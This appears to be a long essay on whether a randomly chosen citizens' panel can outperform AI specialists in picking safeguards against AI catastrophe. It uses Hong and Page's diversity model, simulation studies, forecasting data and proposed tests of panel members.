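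If a question has only two possible answers, either one person can solve it alone or no group can solve it. The proof uses three of the assumptions from the previous section. Suppose the question is whether to pause the training of frontier systems, and that pausing is better. (The argument works the same way if it is worse.) The theorem assumes that somebody in the pool can move on from "don't pause", and the only other answer is "pause". Since no solver makes an answer worse, she also stays at "pause" if she starts there. She therefore finds the best answer from both starting points, but the theorem also assumes that every solver fails from at least one. In symbols, if X = {x, x\*} and φ(x) ≠ x, then φ(x) = x\*, and φ(x\*) = x\* as well, so φ never fails. If instead nobody can move on from "don't pause", the whole pool is stuck there.

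A varied group may still be useful for a yes-or-no question, but the case for it has to rest on other grounds, such as results about voting. Duijf (2026) studies two-option questions as a separate problem in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*.

The assumptions can all hold with eight packages, ranked from 1 (the worst) to 8 (the best). For example, seven members might each be able to make only one improvement. One can move from package 1 to 2, another from 2 to 3, and so on. Each member alone fails to reach package 8 from at least six of the eight starting points, but together they always reach it.

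The model suits a question whose good answers are difficult to think of and easy to recognise. If the eight packages were all on a printed list, members who could see how good each one was would read down it and pick the best, and the question would not be hard. The eight packages should therefore be starting points that members may change or combine. Ten measures that can each be included or left out make 1,024 packages, which is too many to compare one by one.

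Research on group intelligence also supports leaving the answers open. *Diversity discovers better problems, not just better solutions*, the NOMIS Foundation's summary of a review of that research, reports that diversity helps most with complex, open-ended problems. It is less likely to help with well-defined ones such as pub quizzes and yes-or-no political forecasts, where a varied group may also find discussion slower and more difficult. Organisers can still narrow the question by specifying exactly what members should try to reduce, while letting them invent ways of reducing it.

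### Writing and testing the question

The following steps put this into practice:

1. Choose one outcome and give it a threshold and a period. "An AI catastrophe" leaves too much room for interpretation. "An event caused mainly by AI systems that kills at least a million people within ten years" leaves much less, although it omits lasting harms that kill nobody.
2. Settle the trade-offs first. If the government won't accept more than a year's delay, it should announce that limit and take responsibility for it, so that members don't each apply their own.
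3. Ask members to agree on criteria, and on what counts as evidence, before they see the packages. Otherwise they may choose criteria that suit a favourite.
4. Offer several packages and allow members to alter them.
5. Try the wording on a dozen people who are not on the panel. Give them an invented sheet with the chance of catastrophe under each package and ask for a ranking. Everybody should give the same one, and anyone who doesn't is probably answering a different question. Then replace the probabilities with findings on each criterion. If people now disagree, the likely causes are their factual beliefs, the weights they give the criteria or their standards of evidence.

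The example panel's question might then read: "Which safeguards would leave the lowest chance that AI systems cause the deaths of a million or more people in the next ten years? Your answer should start from these eight packages, which you may change or combine, and must not delay any release by more than a year."

Organisers can check for shared scoring during the panel by asking members to rank the original eight packages in private. Eight packages make 28 pairs, and two people who ranked them at random would agree on the order of 14 pairs on average. If members agree on only slightly more than that, they are not scoring alike. High agreement shows that members share a ranking, but organisers need a separate check to find out whether each member scores correctly.

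Other signs appear in the discussion. The panel may keep returning to a package it had already left, although nobody has brought new information. Members may defend their choices by citing jobs or national prestige, which the question excludes. It also helps to ask each member what finding would change her ranking. If she can't think of one, she is probably scoring the packages on something the evidence doesn't address.

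## Check whether AI risk experts are the group the model beats

A panel that scores the packages correctly may still do worse than the specialists the government could have asked instead. Hong and Page's random groups beat top scorers who searched in similar ways and whose scores were largely luck. Specialists would be harder to beat if they search differently from one another or if their skill carries over from question to question, and organisers can check for both.

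### Luck on a random ring

*Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, the preprint of a 2019 paper by Grim, Singer and colleagues, shows why they call the top scorers lucky. It lists the nine best solvers on each of ten random rings, where each solver has a list of three step sizes from 1 to 12. On the first ring, all nine have both 4 and 12, and together they use only five of the 12 step sizes. On the second and third rings, none of the nine best has a 4 or a 12. Over 100 rings, each step size appears in 19% to 32% of the best solvers' lists. If no step size had a general advantage, the figure would be about 25% for each.

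So the best solvers on a ring are alike, but what they share doesn't help on the next ring. *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) compares them to wine judges. Robert Hodgson secretly included several pours of the same wine in the tastings at the California State Fair. A judge's scores for the same wine typically varied by about four points on a 20-point scale, and only 10% of the judges in a given year reliably scored it within one medal category. Hodgson found that a judge's consistency in one year did not predict her consistency in the next, even though the consistent judges had looked like the real experts.

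Hong and Page's top scorers lack what Holman and colleagues call "predictive expertise", meaning success that a person can repeat on new problems of the same kind. When Holman and colleagues split a random ring into two halves, the solvers' scores on the first half explained only 1% of the variation in their scores on the second. They conclude that the simulation shows only that a diverse group typically does best on problems with no real experts. Landemore wants to apply the result in areas that do have real experts, and they think the original model doesn't support her use of it there.

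### Adding structure to the ring

To see what happens when there is real skill, Grim and colleagues made the ring more predictable, so that similar answers get similar scores. With a smoothing factor of 5, the program gives point 1 a random value, jumps ahead by a random number of places between 1 and 10, and gives that point another random value. It then fills the gap with a roughly straight line. If point 1 is 20 and point 7 is 80, the points between them get about 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. A higher smoothing factor makes the slopes longer, and a factor of 0 gives Hong and Page's original ring.

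The "experts" are still the nine solvers with the highest average scores, but Grim and colleagues could now check whether those scores reflected skill by running all 1,320 solvers on pairs of rings with the same smoothing factor. The percentages below are the squares of the correlations they report. The last column compares groups of nine working in relay, with steps of up to 12.

| Smoothing factor | Variation in scores on one ring explained by scores on another | Better group |
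|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | random solvers |
| 1 | 79% | random solvers |
| 2 | 93% | random solvers |
| 3 | 96% | random solvers |
| 4 | 97% | about level |
| 6 | 96% | best solvers |
| 20 | 91% | best solvers |

As the smoothing factor rises, skill starts to carry over almost immediately, but the best solvers don't take the lead until the factor passes 4. Grim and colleagues say that the two changes happen at roughly, though not exactly, the same point. At smoothing factors of 1 to 3, the top scorers are real experts by any reasonable test, and they still lose to a random group. So showing that AI specialists' skill carries over doesn't show that they would beat a varied group of capable people.

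The best solvers eventually gain a small lead. At a smoothing factor of 6, they average 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.756 for the random group. The random group's lead on the original ring was several times larger. The crossing point is also imprecise, since it fell between 5 and 6 in another set of runs in the same paper.

The best solvers also become alike for a better reason than before. At a smoothing factor of 5, nearly all of them have both 1 and 12 in their lists. Grim and colleagues aren't sure why certain step sizes do so well, but they suggest that a step of 1 lets a solver climb any slope to the top, while a step of 12 gives her the best chance of crossing a valley. These solvers resemble specialists who have all learned the same good methods. If AI specialists think alike, they may share a blind spot or they may have learned what works, and an organiser can't tell which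 from the likeness alone.

The advantage of the best solvers also depends on how many step sizes exist. With a smoothing factor of 8, the best solvers win if steps can be up to 12 long, but the random group wins if steps can be up to 24 or more. Grim and colleagues offer a very rough "rule of three", which says that random groups do better when the number of available step sizes is at least three times the smoothing factor. Part of the reason is that random groups hold more varied steps when there are more to choose from. By a quick calculation, nine random solvers hold about 11 different steps between them when 12 are available and about 17 when 24 are, while the best solvers still share a few good ones. On very smooth rings, with smoothing factors between 20 and 30, the single best solver working alone beats nine random solvers working in relay even when there are 24 step sizes.

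The number of step sizes represents the ideas and methods that people could bring to the problem. For AI safeguards this number is probably large, because computer security, law, economics and the study of accidents may all be relevant. That favours a varied group, provided its members have some of these methods. Holman and colleagues point out that one could give some solvers more steps than others, and comparing specialists with residents would probably require this change.

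### Problems with a method

In *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021) change the ring in another way. They argue that Hong and Page's problem is too simple for ability to matter, so they add a "stairway" to the random ring, a sequence of points with rising values, spaced so that only certain steps lead from one to the next. If the points are 5 or 12 places apart, a solver with both 5 and 12 in her list can climb the stairway, while other solvers soon lose it among the random values. The best performers are now the solvers who know which steps to use.

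The same two philosophers summarise the results in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. When a stairway needs three different steps, the high-ability groups generally do better than the random groups. Their lead shrinks as the groups grow and is no longer significant beyond about ten members. When both the group and the number of different steps are large, the random groups have a slight advantage.

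This seems intuitive, because a solver with only three steps can't climb a stairway that needs six, however able she is. For the example panel, an organiser can ask whether anyone's training covers every step from a weak package to a good one. Someone who can design a test for dangerous abilities may know nothing about how to stop a company from hiding the results. If the steps come from several professions, the best people in one profession will all get stuck at the same point. Specialists from several professions would also solve this problem, and each would know her own step well.

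The pair also tried a model that is closer to choosing a package of safeguards. Each answer is a string of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to include outside testing or a cap on computing power, and each heuristic reverses a fixed set of those decisions. For example, one heuristic might reverse the third and seventh decisions together. With 20 decisions and random scores, the high-ability and random groups showed no systematic difference. The high-ability groups did much better only when they started from the same answer and used their heuristics in the same order as in the individual tests that selected them.

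This last result is a reason to be cautious about choosing experts by their past success, because the advantage disappeared when the starting point and the order changed. It is weak evidence about diversity. Reversing the same decisions twice brings a solver back to where she was, so somebody with three heuristics can reach at most eight of more than a million answers, including the one she starts from. Reijula and Kuorikoski think this flaw explains why diversity didn't help and that the model needs a different kind of heuristic.

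In the simulations, varied groups do better on random rings. Their lead disappears as the problem becomes more predictable, and the best performers usually win on smooth rings or on stairways with few steps. Between these extremes, the result depends on how many heuristics exist, how large the groups are and how members combine their answers. A tournament, where everybody searches from the same answer and the best result starts the next round, helps random groups more than a relay does. Only two teams produced these results. Holman, Berger, Singer, Grim and Bramson all worked on both papers about smoothing, so those papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. The agreement between the two teams is more convincing because stairways and smooth slopes are different kinds of structure.

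### Is the risk of AI catastrophe a predictable problem?

The landscape for AI risk can be smooth rather than random even though nobody knows whether a catastrophe will happen. Suppose each extra month of outside testing lowered the chance of catastrophe over ten years by a tenth of a percentage point. We still couldn't know whether a catastrophe would happen, but the packages would lie on a smooth slope, and anybody who understood this could improve a package by adding months of testing. Landemore's point that an assembly can't foresee its problems doesn't settle whether the landscape is random, because an unforeseen problem can also have a smooth one.

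What makes the landscape rugged is that safeguards can depend on each other. Here is an invented example with two of them:

| Safeguards | Chance of catastrophe over ten years |
|---|---|
| neither | 4% |
| outside testing only | 4.5% |
| a rule for halting a training run only | 4.2% |
| both | 2% |

Testing alone makes things slightly worse in this example, because a passed test reassures people and nobody has to act on a failed one. A halting rule alone also makes things worse, because without good tests it stops the wrong runs and encourages developers to hide problems. A member who considers one change at a time will adopt neither safeguard, even though having both would halve the risk. The more often safeguards interact like this, the less a person can learn about one package of safeguards from a similar one.

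But the landscape also depends on the solver's understanding of the problem, which Holman and colleagues explain is represented by the order of the points on the ring. With perfect understanding, the values would rise steadily from the worst answer to the best, while Hong and Page's ring represents no understanding at all. A specialist who knows that tests are useless without a halting rule will treat the two as a single measure, so she goes from 4% to 2% in one move and avoids the trap in the table. A resident who hasn't learned this gets stuck when choosing among the same four packages.

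This is a serious problem for applying the simulations to AI risk. They put every solver on the same ring, so they can't compare people who see a pattern in which options are better with people to whom the results look random. The simulations therefore underestimate specialists who understand how safeguards work. Specialists whose theory is wrong will still arrange the packages neatly, but they will work towards a bad one, and they may be more confident about it than a resident would be.

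Evidence about experts in other fields is mixed. Grim and colleagues begin their paper with Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts did little better at forecasting than dilettantes or simple rules that extrapolate from the past. Tetlock also found that "foxes", who follow many leads and criticise their own ideas, did measurably better than "hedgehogs", who stretch one big idea to cover every new case. In politics, then, some people did forecast better than others, but their skill came more from how they reasoned than from expert status.

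Much of the example panel's question is political in this sense. Members have to judge whether developers would obey a rule for ten years and whether other countries would copy it, and Tetlock's results are a reason not to expect much from specialists on such questions. Other parts are technical, such as whether a given test would catch a dangerous ability. People who test AI systems do similar work on many systems and sometimes find out later what they missed, so their skill is more likely to carry over.

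The question as a whole probably lies in the middle, where the simulations disagree about which group wins. Holman and colleagues also warn against applying the models directly to real institutions without first showing that the real problem resembles the simulated one. They mention that some problems may consist of smooth slopes separated by wide troughs. On such a problem, an outsider might get the group across a trough, and the specialists would then be better at climbing the slope beyond it.

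### Testing specialists for skill that carries over

Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, but some people have records on smaller questions about AI that have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and practised forecasters about AI and other risks in a 2022 tournament, and it now surveys a standing panel of experts. Some people a government might invite may therefore already have scores. The organisers can ask the others short-term forecasting questions.

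A single high score could be luck, as it was for the wine judges. The following checks help to separate luck from skill:

1. Divide each person's resolved questions into an earlier and a later set, and see whether the people who did well on the first also did well on the second. With 50 forecasters, a correlation below about 0.28 could easily be due to chance. A correlation of 0.5 means that the earlier scores explain a quarter of the variation in the later ones.
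2. Choose periods in which different things happened. If AI progress is faster than expected for two years, a forecaster who always answers "sooner" will do well on 20 questions about it, but she has really made one good guess.
3. Compare the specialists with a simple rule, such as assuming that the latest trend will continue. Tetlock's experts looked much less impressive after this comparison.
4. Score questions about safeguards separately from questions about what AI systems will be able to do. Somebody may be very good at predicting when a system will pass an exam and have no idea whether a reporting rule will work.

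If the specialists pass all four, they would have predictive expertise about near-term AI questions, but that would still be far from showing they can predict the chance of catastrophe over ten years. Organisers can check whether this gap matters for their purpose by asking the same people to rank the eight packages. If the accurate forecasters rank them much as the inaccurate ones do, it makes little difference whether accuracy carries over to the longer-term question, and the organisers can't use the scores to choose between specialists who disagree. If the rankings differ, there is some reason to give more weight to the accurate group, though not a very strong one.

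A failed test is easier to interpret. If specialists' scores in one period don't predict their scores in the next, the specialists are like the top scorers in Hong and Page's model, at least on the questions the organisers could check.

### Different conclusions and different heuristics

Surveys that ask specialists for the chance of AI catastrophe, or for the year in which AI will match humans at most tasks, measure their conclusions rather than their heuristics, which are what the model is about. The wide range of answers therefore doesn't prove that specialists think differently from one another.

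In the model, one heuristic can lead to several conclusions. In Romaniega's example with four answers, Solver 1 stops at b when she starts from a, but reaches d when she starts from c. Two specialists who reason in the same way could therefore disagree if one began her career believing that AI systems are easy to control and the other believing the opposite. Different heuristics can also lead to the same conclusion. Solvers 1 and 3 both stop at b when they start from a, but only Solver 1 can improve on c.

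Suppose the government invites 50 specialists, of whom 25 put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 25 put it at 20%. Everyone in the first camp reasons from the history of earlier technologies, and everyone in the second reasons from what a very capable system would have an incentive to do. If there are 20 relevant heuristics and each camp uses three that the other doesn't, the group's coverage is six out of 20, or 30%. Another 50 people might all put the chance at 5% but use 16 of the 20 heuristics between them, a coverage of 80%. A survey of probabilities would make the first group look far more diverse.

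The two camps may still be useful to each other, because each can move on from some answers where the other gets stuck. But once the group has one able member from each camp, the other 48 add almost nothing to its coverage. (They could still share the work or catch mistakes, which the model ignores.)

Some disagreement among experts is noise rather than a difference in heuristics. James Shanteau and his collaborators, whose work Grim and colleagues also cite, found remarkably little agreement among supposed experts such as stockbrokers and livestock judges. In clinical psychology and medical pathology, they found that experts often disagreed with their own earlier judgments. If two specialists differ no more than one specialist differs from herself a month later, their disagreement is mostly noise, which a group can't rely on to get past a sticking point.

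To measure directly how similarly specialists search for improvements, organisers can give them all the same mediocre package and ask each one how she would improve it and how she thought of the change. They can then count the different improvements as they add specialists one by one. If the first ten people suggest 18 improvements and the next 40 add only two more, the specialists search in similar ways, whatever they think about the chance of catastrophe. If the total is still rising steadily at the fiftieth person, their searches differ. Organisers can also give a few specialists a similar package a month later to see how much each person's suggestions change.

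Two people may describe the same idea in different words, so before the suggestions are counted, someone who doesn't know who wrote them should decide which ones match. A long list may also consist mostly of bad ideas, and neither the organisers nor the panel can observe the score. But the organisers can show each suggestion to specialists from the other camp and ask whether they would accept it as an improvement.

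It also helps to ask whether each specialist can explain the main arguments about AI risk, including the ones she rejects. Someone who has built AI systems for 20 years may never have read a particular argument about how such systems could escape control, and she can't search with a heuristic she doesn't know. If most of the disagreement between the camps comes from such gaps in knowledge, a day of reading might remove it, and the organisers would learn little from treating the camps as two settled ways of thinking.

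### Training, employers and funders

Specialists could search for solutions in similar ways because they took similar courses, work for the same few employers or depend on the same sources of money. Shared training gives them the same tools. An employer can make some answers awkward to suggest, so that staff who have thought of a strict cap on computing power keep quiet about it. If a funder supports only people who already favour one approach, the field will gradually fill up with them, even if the funder changes nobody's mind.

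This can also happen to experts who don't work for AI developers. A specialist whose grant depends on the danger being serious may stop before reaching packages that treat it as manageable, just as a specialist at a developer may stop before reaching packages that would hurt the company. If everyone in the expert group has the same interest, they will tend to stop in the same places, much as the copies of Solver 1 did.

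Organisers can record each specialist's field of study, past and present employers and main source of income, and compare these with the improvements she suggested. If the suggestions cluster by employer, inviting people from several employers will add variety. If people from very different careers suggest the same things, the similarity has another cause, possibly that the ideas are good. On the smooth rings, for example, the best solvers all had a step of 1 because a step of 1 works.

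How the government picks its experts also matters. The 50 most-cited researchers in one field might all have had similar training. A government that invited ten people from each of five fields would get a less uniform group, even if some of them were less distinguished.

### Which group to prefer

The two checks can come out in four ways:

| | Specialists search alike | Specialists search differently |
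|---|---|---|
| **Their skill carries over** | Capable outsiders may be able to improve on the specialists' answer. | The model gives no reason to replace the specialists. |
| **Their skill doesn't carry over** | A varied, capable group should do better. | The specialists are already like a random group. |

The bottom left is Hong and Page's own case. Anyone applying the diversity-beats-ability result to AI risk should try to show that AI specialists belong there. The specialists' disagreement with one another doesn't rule this out, for the reasons given above, but it doesn't support it either.

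If the specialists differ in their heuristics, the argument for replacing them fails whether or not their skill carries over, because their group already has the variety that was supposed to be the lay panel's advantage. A lay panel might be even more varied, and if the specialists have no real skill, it might do just as well. The government could then choose between the groups on other grounds, such as cost or fairness.

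The top left is harder to judge. On the ring, random groups still win at low smoothing factors, and at higher ones if there are enough heuristics to draw on. The specialists might also be alike because they have found the right methods. A sensible government would probably keep some specialists here and add people who search differently, since mixed groups often do better in these simulations than either type alone.

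Where the model favours outsiders, they needn't be lay people. It requires members who can improve an answer and who get stuck in different places from the specialists. An investigator of aircraft accidents might ask who has the authority to stop a training run overnight, and a tax inspector might ask how a company could split one large run into several small ones to stay under a cap. The government could invite 50 people like this directly. If one adult in 1,000 has experience of this kind, a lottery that picks 50 residents has only about a 5% chance of including anyone who does.

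## Check whether lay members can improve an answer

A lay member who searches differently from the specialists helps only if some of her changes are improvements and the group keeps them. The capability condition requires her to either replace any given safeguard package with a better one or leave it alone. When someone else offers a better package, she also must not return the group to the worse one.

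People need two abilities to improve an answer, which the model combines into one. They have to propose a change, and they have to recognise whether the changed package is better than the current one. Hong and Page's solvers differ only in what they propose, because they never get a comparison wrong. Real people can be good at one and bad at the other. A retired teacher may have no idea how to improve a testing rule but see at once that it is weaker if developers can choose their own testers.

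### Bad ideas and bad comparisons

The example with four answers shows why the difference matters. Solver 1 moves from a to b and from c to d, Solver 2 from b to c, and Solver 3 from a to b, so together they always reach d, the best answer. If a fourth member joins and always suggests a, the other three can see that a is the worst answer, so they ignore her and still reach d, only more slowly.

Suppose instead that there is no fourth member, but Solver 3 wrongly believes that b is better than c. If the three take turns in order, starting at a, Solver 1 moves to b, Solver 2 moves to c and Solver 3 moves back to b. Solver 1 can't improve on b, so Solver 2 moves to c again and Solver 3 moves back again. Solver 1 knows how to get from c to d, but the group is never at c when her turn comes.

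The group might avoid this if its members spoke in a different order. If everyone who wants to change the answer is equally likely to speak next, and the group gives up as soon as one member reverses another's change (Romaniega's model of a deadlock), the group's average score falls from 1 to about 0.84. Solver 1 scores 0.75 alone, so one mistaken comparison reduces the group's lead over her by more than half.

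The group could also require a majority to approve each change. Solvers 1 and 2 would then outvote Solver 3, and her mistake would do no more harm than any other bad suggestion. But if two of the three believed b was better than c, they would reject c whenever Solver 2 offered it, and the group would never leave b. So a panel can include many people with poor ideas, but it can't work if most members misjudge the same comparison.

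### What "smart" has to mean

Page's wording of the condition is much looser than the formal one. He requires that one could list each solver's sticking points, and he restates this as "all problem solvers are smart". Romaniega points out that the restatement doesn't follow. A solver who replaces every answer with the worst one has a single sticking point, so she meets the condition. On the example panel, even someone who chooses packages at random has a list of at most eight entries.

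In Landemore's version, members should be "relatively smart (or not too dumb)" so that they don't get stuck at very poor answers. This is closer to what people mean by competence, and readers have taken Page to mean something similar. A 2008 post on the economics site Econlib praised his book for showing that diversity helps a group of smart, informed people but doesn't make up for incompetence.

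But Solver 3 is not too dumb, and her one mistake still made the search fail. In Romaniega's theorem that ability beats diversity, only one member of the diverse group ever makes an answer worse, and only from one starting point, yet this is enough to stop the group from always finding the best answer. The theorem doesn't establish how much the group loses, and in a large group with many answers it could be very little. Organisers therefore don't need perfect members, but they need a rough idea of how often members misjudge a comparison and whether different members misjudge the same ones.

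### Lay forecasts about AI

A quiz on how AI systems work would be a poor guide to whether lay members can improve an answer, because someone can know how developers train a model and still miss an obvious gap in a reporting rule. Forecasts are somewhat better evidence, since they require judgment and can be checked later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who earned that title through accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, cites research in which superforecasters' accuracy persisted over several years. They are a useful comparison for a lay panel because the tournament organisers selected them for judgment rather than knowledge of AI.

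One set of questions concerned a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a curve to an AI system's successes and failures. The 80% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts that the system will succeed 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. These were the median forecasts:

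| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record can't fall, so the public's median for 2026 was already too low with more than seven months left in the year. The other two medians were still slightly above the record.

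The forecasts for 2026 are close together, and an error of six minutes isn't serious. The longer forecasts differ much more. The public's medians imply that the horizon would double in the eight months to the end of 2026, then take about another decade to grow from 3 hours to 8, which is less than one and a half doublings. (The two medians may come from different people, so it's possible that no individual holds this odd combination of views.) Nobody can score the 8-hour forecasts yet, and doing so may become difficult. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

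The public's average answer also changed less. The institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, but the public's rose by only 0.07, to 7.25. We won't know for years whether the larger revisions were right.

Ordinary people also trail superforecasters on questions that have nothing to do with AI. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, discusses ForecastBench, which the same institute runs. Its questions, according to Epoch AI, come from prediction markets and from databases of economic, financial and conflict data. On its scale, somebody who always answers 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8, Harford reports,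 so ordinary people achieve about two-thirds of the superforecasters' improvement on coin-flipping. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cautions that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. (Good Judgment runs a forecasting business built on superforecasters, so it has an interest in how they compare.)

Specialist knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. So non-specialists can match specialists on such questions, but the superforecasters had already proved unusually good at forecasting,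 and a lottery would pick very few people like them.

None of these tasks involved comparing safeguards, and a person who underestimates AI progress may still rank the eight packages correctly. But whether some packages are worth choosing depends on how soon AI advances. A member who thinks AI systems won't reliably complete a day's work until 2037 may accept a package that takes eight years to set up, while one who expects this in 2028 would probably reject it.

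### Comparing two options at a time

To recognise a better package, lay members must compare it with the current one, and they have no short proof like the one that settles Landemore's card puzzle. In an animal-behaviour study by Krause and colleagues, a diverse group of people could beat an able one at estimating the number of marbles in a jar, but not at solving an abstract statistical problem. A likely reason is that guesses about marbles err in both directions, while people who misunderstand a statistical problem often do so in the same way. When people judge safeguards, their errors can be scattered like the marble guesses or shared like the statistical mistakes.

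*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer, 2012) describes that study and then reports simulations of groups whose members differ in competence. Each member uses five yes-or-no cues to judge which of two options is better. For a safeguard package, one cue might be whether outsiders can inspect a developer's records. A cue's validity is how often it points to the better option when the two options differ on it. A member checks cues one at a time until she finds one on which the options differ, then picks the option it favours. Members who use "take-the-best" check the most valid cue first, while "minimalist" members check the cues in random order. The group decides by majority vote.

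How much it helps to know the right order depends on how unequal the cues are:

| | Validities of the five cues | Which group does better |
|---|---|---|
| Large differences | 0.86, 0.71, 0.60, 0.57, 0.54 | take-the-best |
| Small differences | 0.71, 0.70, 0.69, 0.68, 0.67 | minimalist, with five or more members |

By a rough calculation from these validities, when the differences are large, a member who knows the order is right about 75% of the time, compared with 65% for one who doesn't. When the differences are small, the figures are about 70% and 68%, so knowing the order helps very little and a group gains more by looking at different cues. When the differences are large, even 100 minimalist members voting together remain far less accurate than one member who knows the order.

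The take-the-best groups in this comparison have the same disadvantage as Hong and Page's best solvers. Everybody knows the same order of cues, so everybody gives the same answer and extra members add nothing. Luan and colleagues instead had each member learn the order from her own small sample of cases. This training gave members some skill but left them with somewhat different orders, and groups of five beat minimalist groups of the same size even when the differences between cues were small, though not by much. They fell behind again only when every member had learned the order perfectly.

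In another simulation, members sometimes misread a cue. These errors made each member less accurate, but groups of five did best with a moderate number of them, because the errors were independent and made members' decisions more varied.

The example panel's chances depend on whether a few considerations matter far more than the rest. Suppose the best sign of a package's safety, by far, is whether anybody can enforce it. Fifty residents who don't know this would do worse than one person who does, but if specialists agree on it, somebody could tell the residents in one sentence. If specialists disagree about which consideration matters most, nobody can teach the right order, but residents who each look at something different lose less by not knowing it.

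But these simulations assume that every member, even a minimalist one, knows which way each cue points. A resident who is reassured by a long list of passed tests, when the developer picked easy ones, is reading a cue backwards. She does worse on that cue than she would by tossing a coin, and if most residents make the same mistake, a larger panel is more likely to make it than a smaller one.

### Whether discussion removes bad contributions

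Landemore doesn't think a group should exclude people for being uninformed. She is arguing against Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends giving knowledgeable citizens more political power. Romaniega quotes her reply that deliberation does most of the filtering of bad input and bad reasoning, so one more uninformed person will at most delay the outcome. She also argues that a group that excludes people will eventually face a problem for which it needed them, and asks why anyone should take that risk.

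Landemore is right about proposals, since the fourth member who kept suggesting *a* did exactly what she describes. But members can filter out bad contributions only if they recognise them, and an uninformed member also takes part in the filtering. If that member and enough others find a bad argument convincing, they will reject the good one.

Romaniega makes a related objection, that Landemore assumes what she needs to show. He argues that unless somebody has checked that members are able enough, there is no reason to expect their discussion to work as the theorem says, and that less able members can leave the group stuck far from the best answer. He adds that if nobody knows which problems a group will face, as Landemore says, nobody knows which members will get in the way either. He thinks her premises better support including everybody above some threshold of ability, although he doesn't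 recommend basing any policy on the theorem.

Landemore does assume a threshold, since she defends random selection on the condition that citizens are minimally competent on average. That isn't quite enough, because the three solvers in the example were competent on average and still kept cycling through the same answers. But her worry about exclusion is reasonable. A person who is bad at judging packages may be the only one who knows how night-shift workers really treat alarms, and the panel would lose that knowledge if the organisers sent her home. They could instead keep her on the panel and make sure that no change depends on one member's judgment.

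### A test with seeded packages

Organisers can test recognition directly by giving each member pairs of packages when the organisers already know which is better. Nobody knows how much risk any package leaves, but organisers can write two versions of one package so that one is clearly worse. For instance, outside testers might report to a regulator in one version, while in the other the developer hires them and may dismiss them before they report. Weakening a safeguard like this is a more reliable way to make a package worse than deleting it, because safeguards interact and a package can occasionally be better without one of its parts.

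To check the answer key, the organisers can ask four specialists, two who think a catastrophe likely and two who think it unlikely, to judge every pair independently. They should drop any pair on which the four don't all choose the intended version. Four people guessing would all choose it only one time in 16.

Each question then shows a current package and a proposed replacement, and the member chooses whether to keep the first or switch to the second. The replacement should be worse in half of the questions, so that somebody who always switches scores 50%. A good writer should also argue for the worse package in half of the questions. Otherwise the test won't catch members who side with the more fluent argument.

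The organisers need a pass mark that few guessers reach and few capable people miss. These are the chances of passing under two possible rules:

| Share of pairs the member judges correctly in the long run | At least 15 right out of 20 | At least 28 right out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% | under 1% |
| 60% | 13% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99% |

With 20 pairs, about one in 50 people who guess will pass, but so many capable people will fail that it would be unfair to exclude anybody based on the result. With 40 pairs, only about 4% of people who are right 80% of the time will fail. The longer test is worth the extra hour if the organisers want to judge individuals. If they only want to know whether residents in general can do the task, 20 pairs each for 50 people is enough, and they can repeat the test with new pairs after the briefing.

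They should also look at the results pair by pair. If each member is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, about ten of the 50 will get any given pair wrong. If 35 get a pair wrong, that suggests a shared misunderstanding, which discussion among the same 50 people may well reinforce.

Even a high score falls short of the formal condition. A member who gets all 20 pairs right might still be wrong 14% of the time, since someone with that error rate has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If 50 members are each right 95% of the time, independently, the chance that all of them judge a given comparison correctly is only about 8%. A relay in which any single member can replace the answer would therefore be fragile even with members this accurate.

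Proposing improvements needs a different test, with a much lower standard. The organisers can give everybody a package with a hidden flaw and ask for one improvement. Most people can find nothing, as long as somebody on the panel spots the flaw and the others recognise that she is right. If one adult in 20 would spot it, a random panel of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one who does.

Neither test measures whether members can judge the risk of catastrophe. The pairs are easy by design, since specialists who disagree about almost everything else agree on them. The panel, however, has to choose between packages on which those specialists differ. A member could get every pair right and still not know whether a cap on computing power is safer than outside testing. The answer key also includes any errors that the specialists share, so a member who avoided one of those errors would lose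 marks.

Forecasting records may eventually help with this. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it hopes to learn, as its forecasts for 2030 resolve, whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold systematically different views about long-term existential risks. Until then, the seeded test is most useful for finding panels that aren't ready. If most members can't see what is wrong with testers whom the developer can dismiss, they may still have good ideas, but somebody else will have to judge those ideas.

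## Recruit for different ways of thinking, not only different backgrounds

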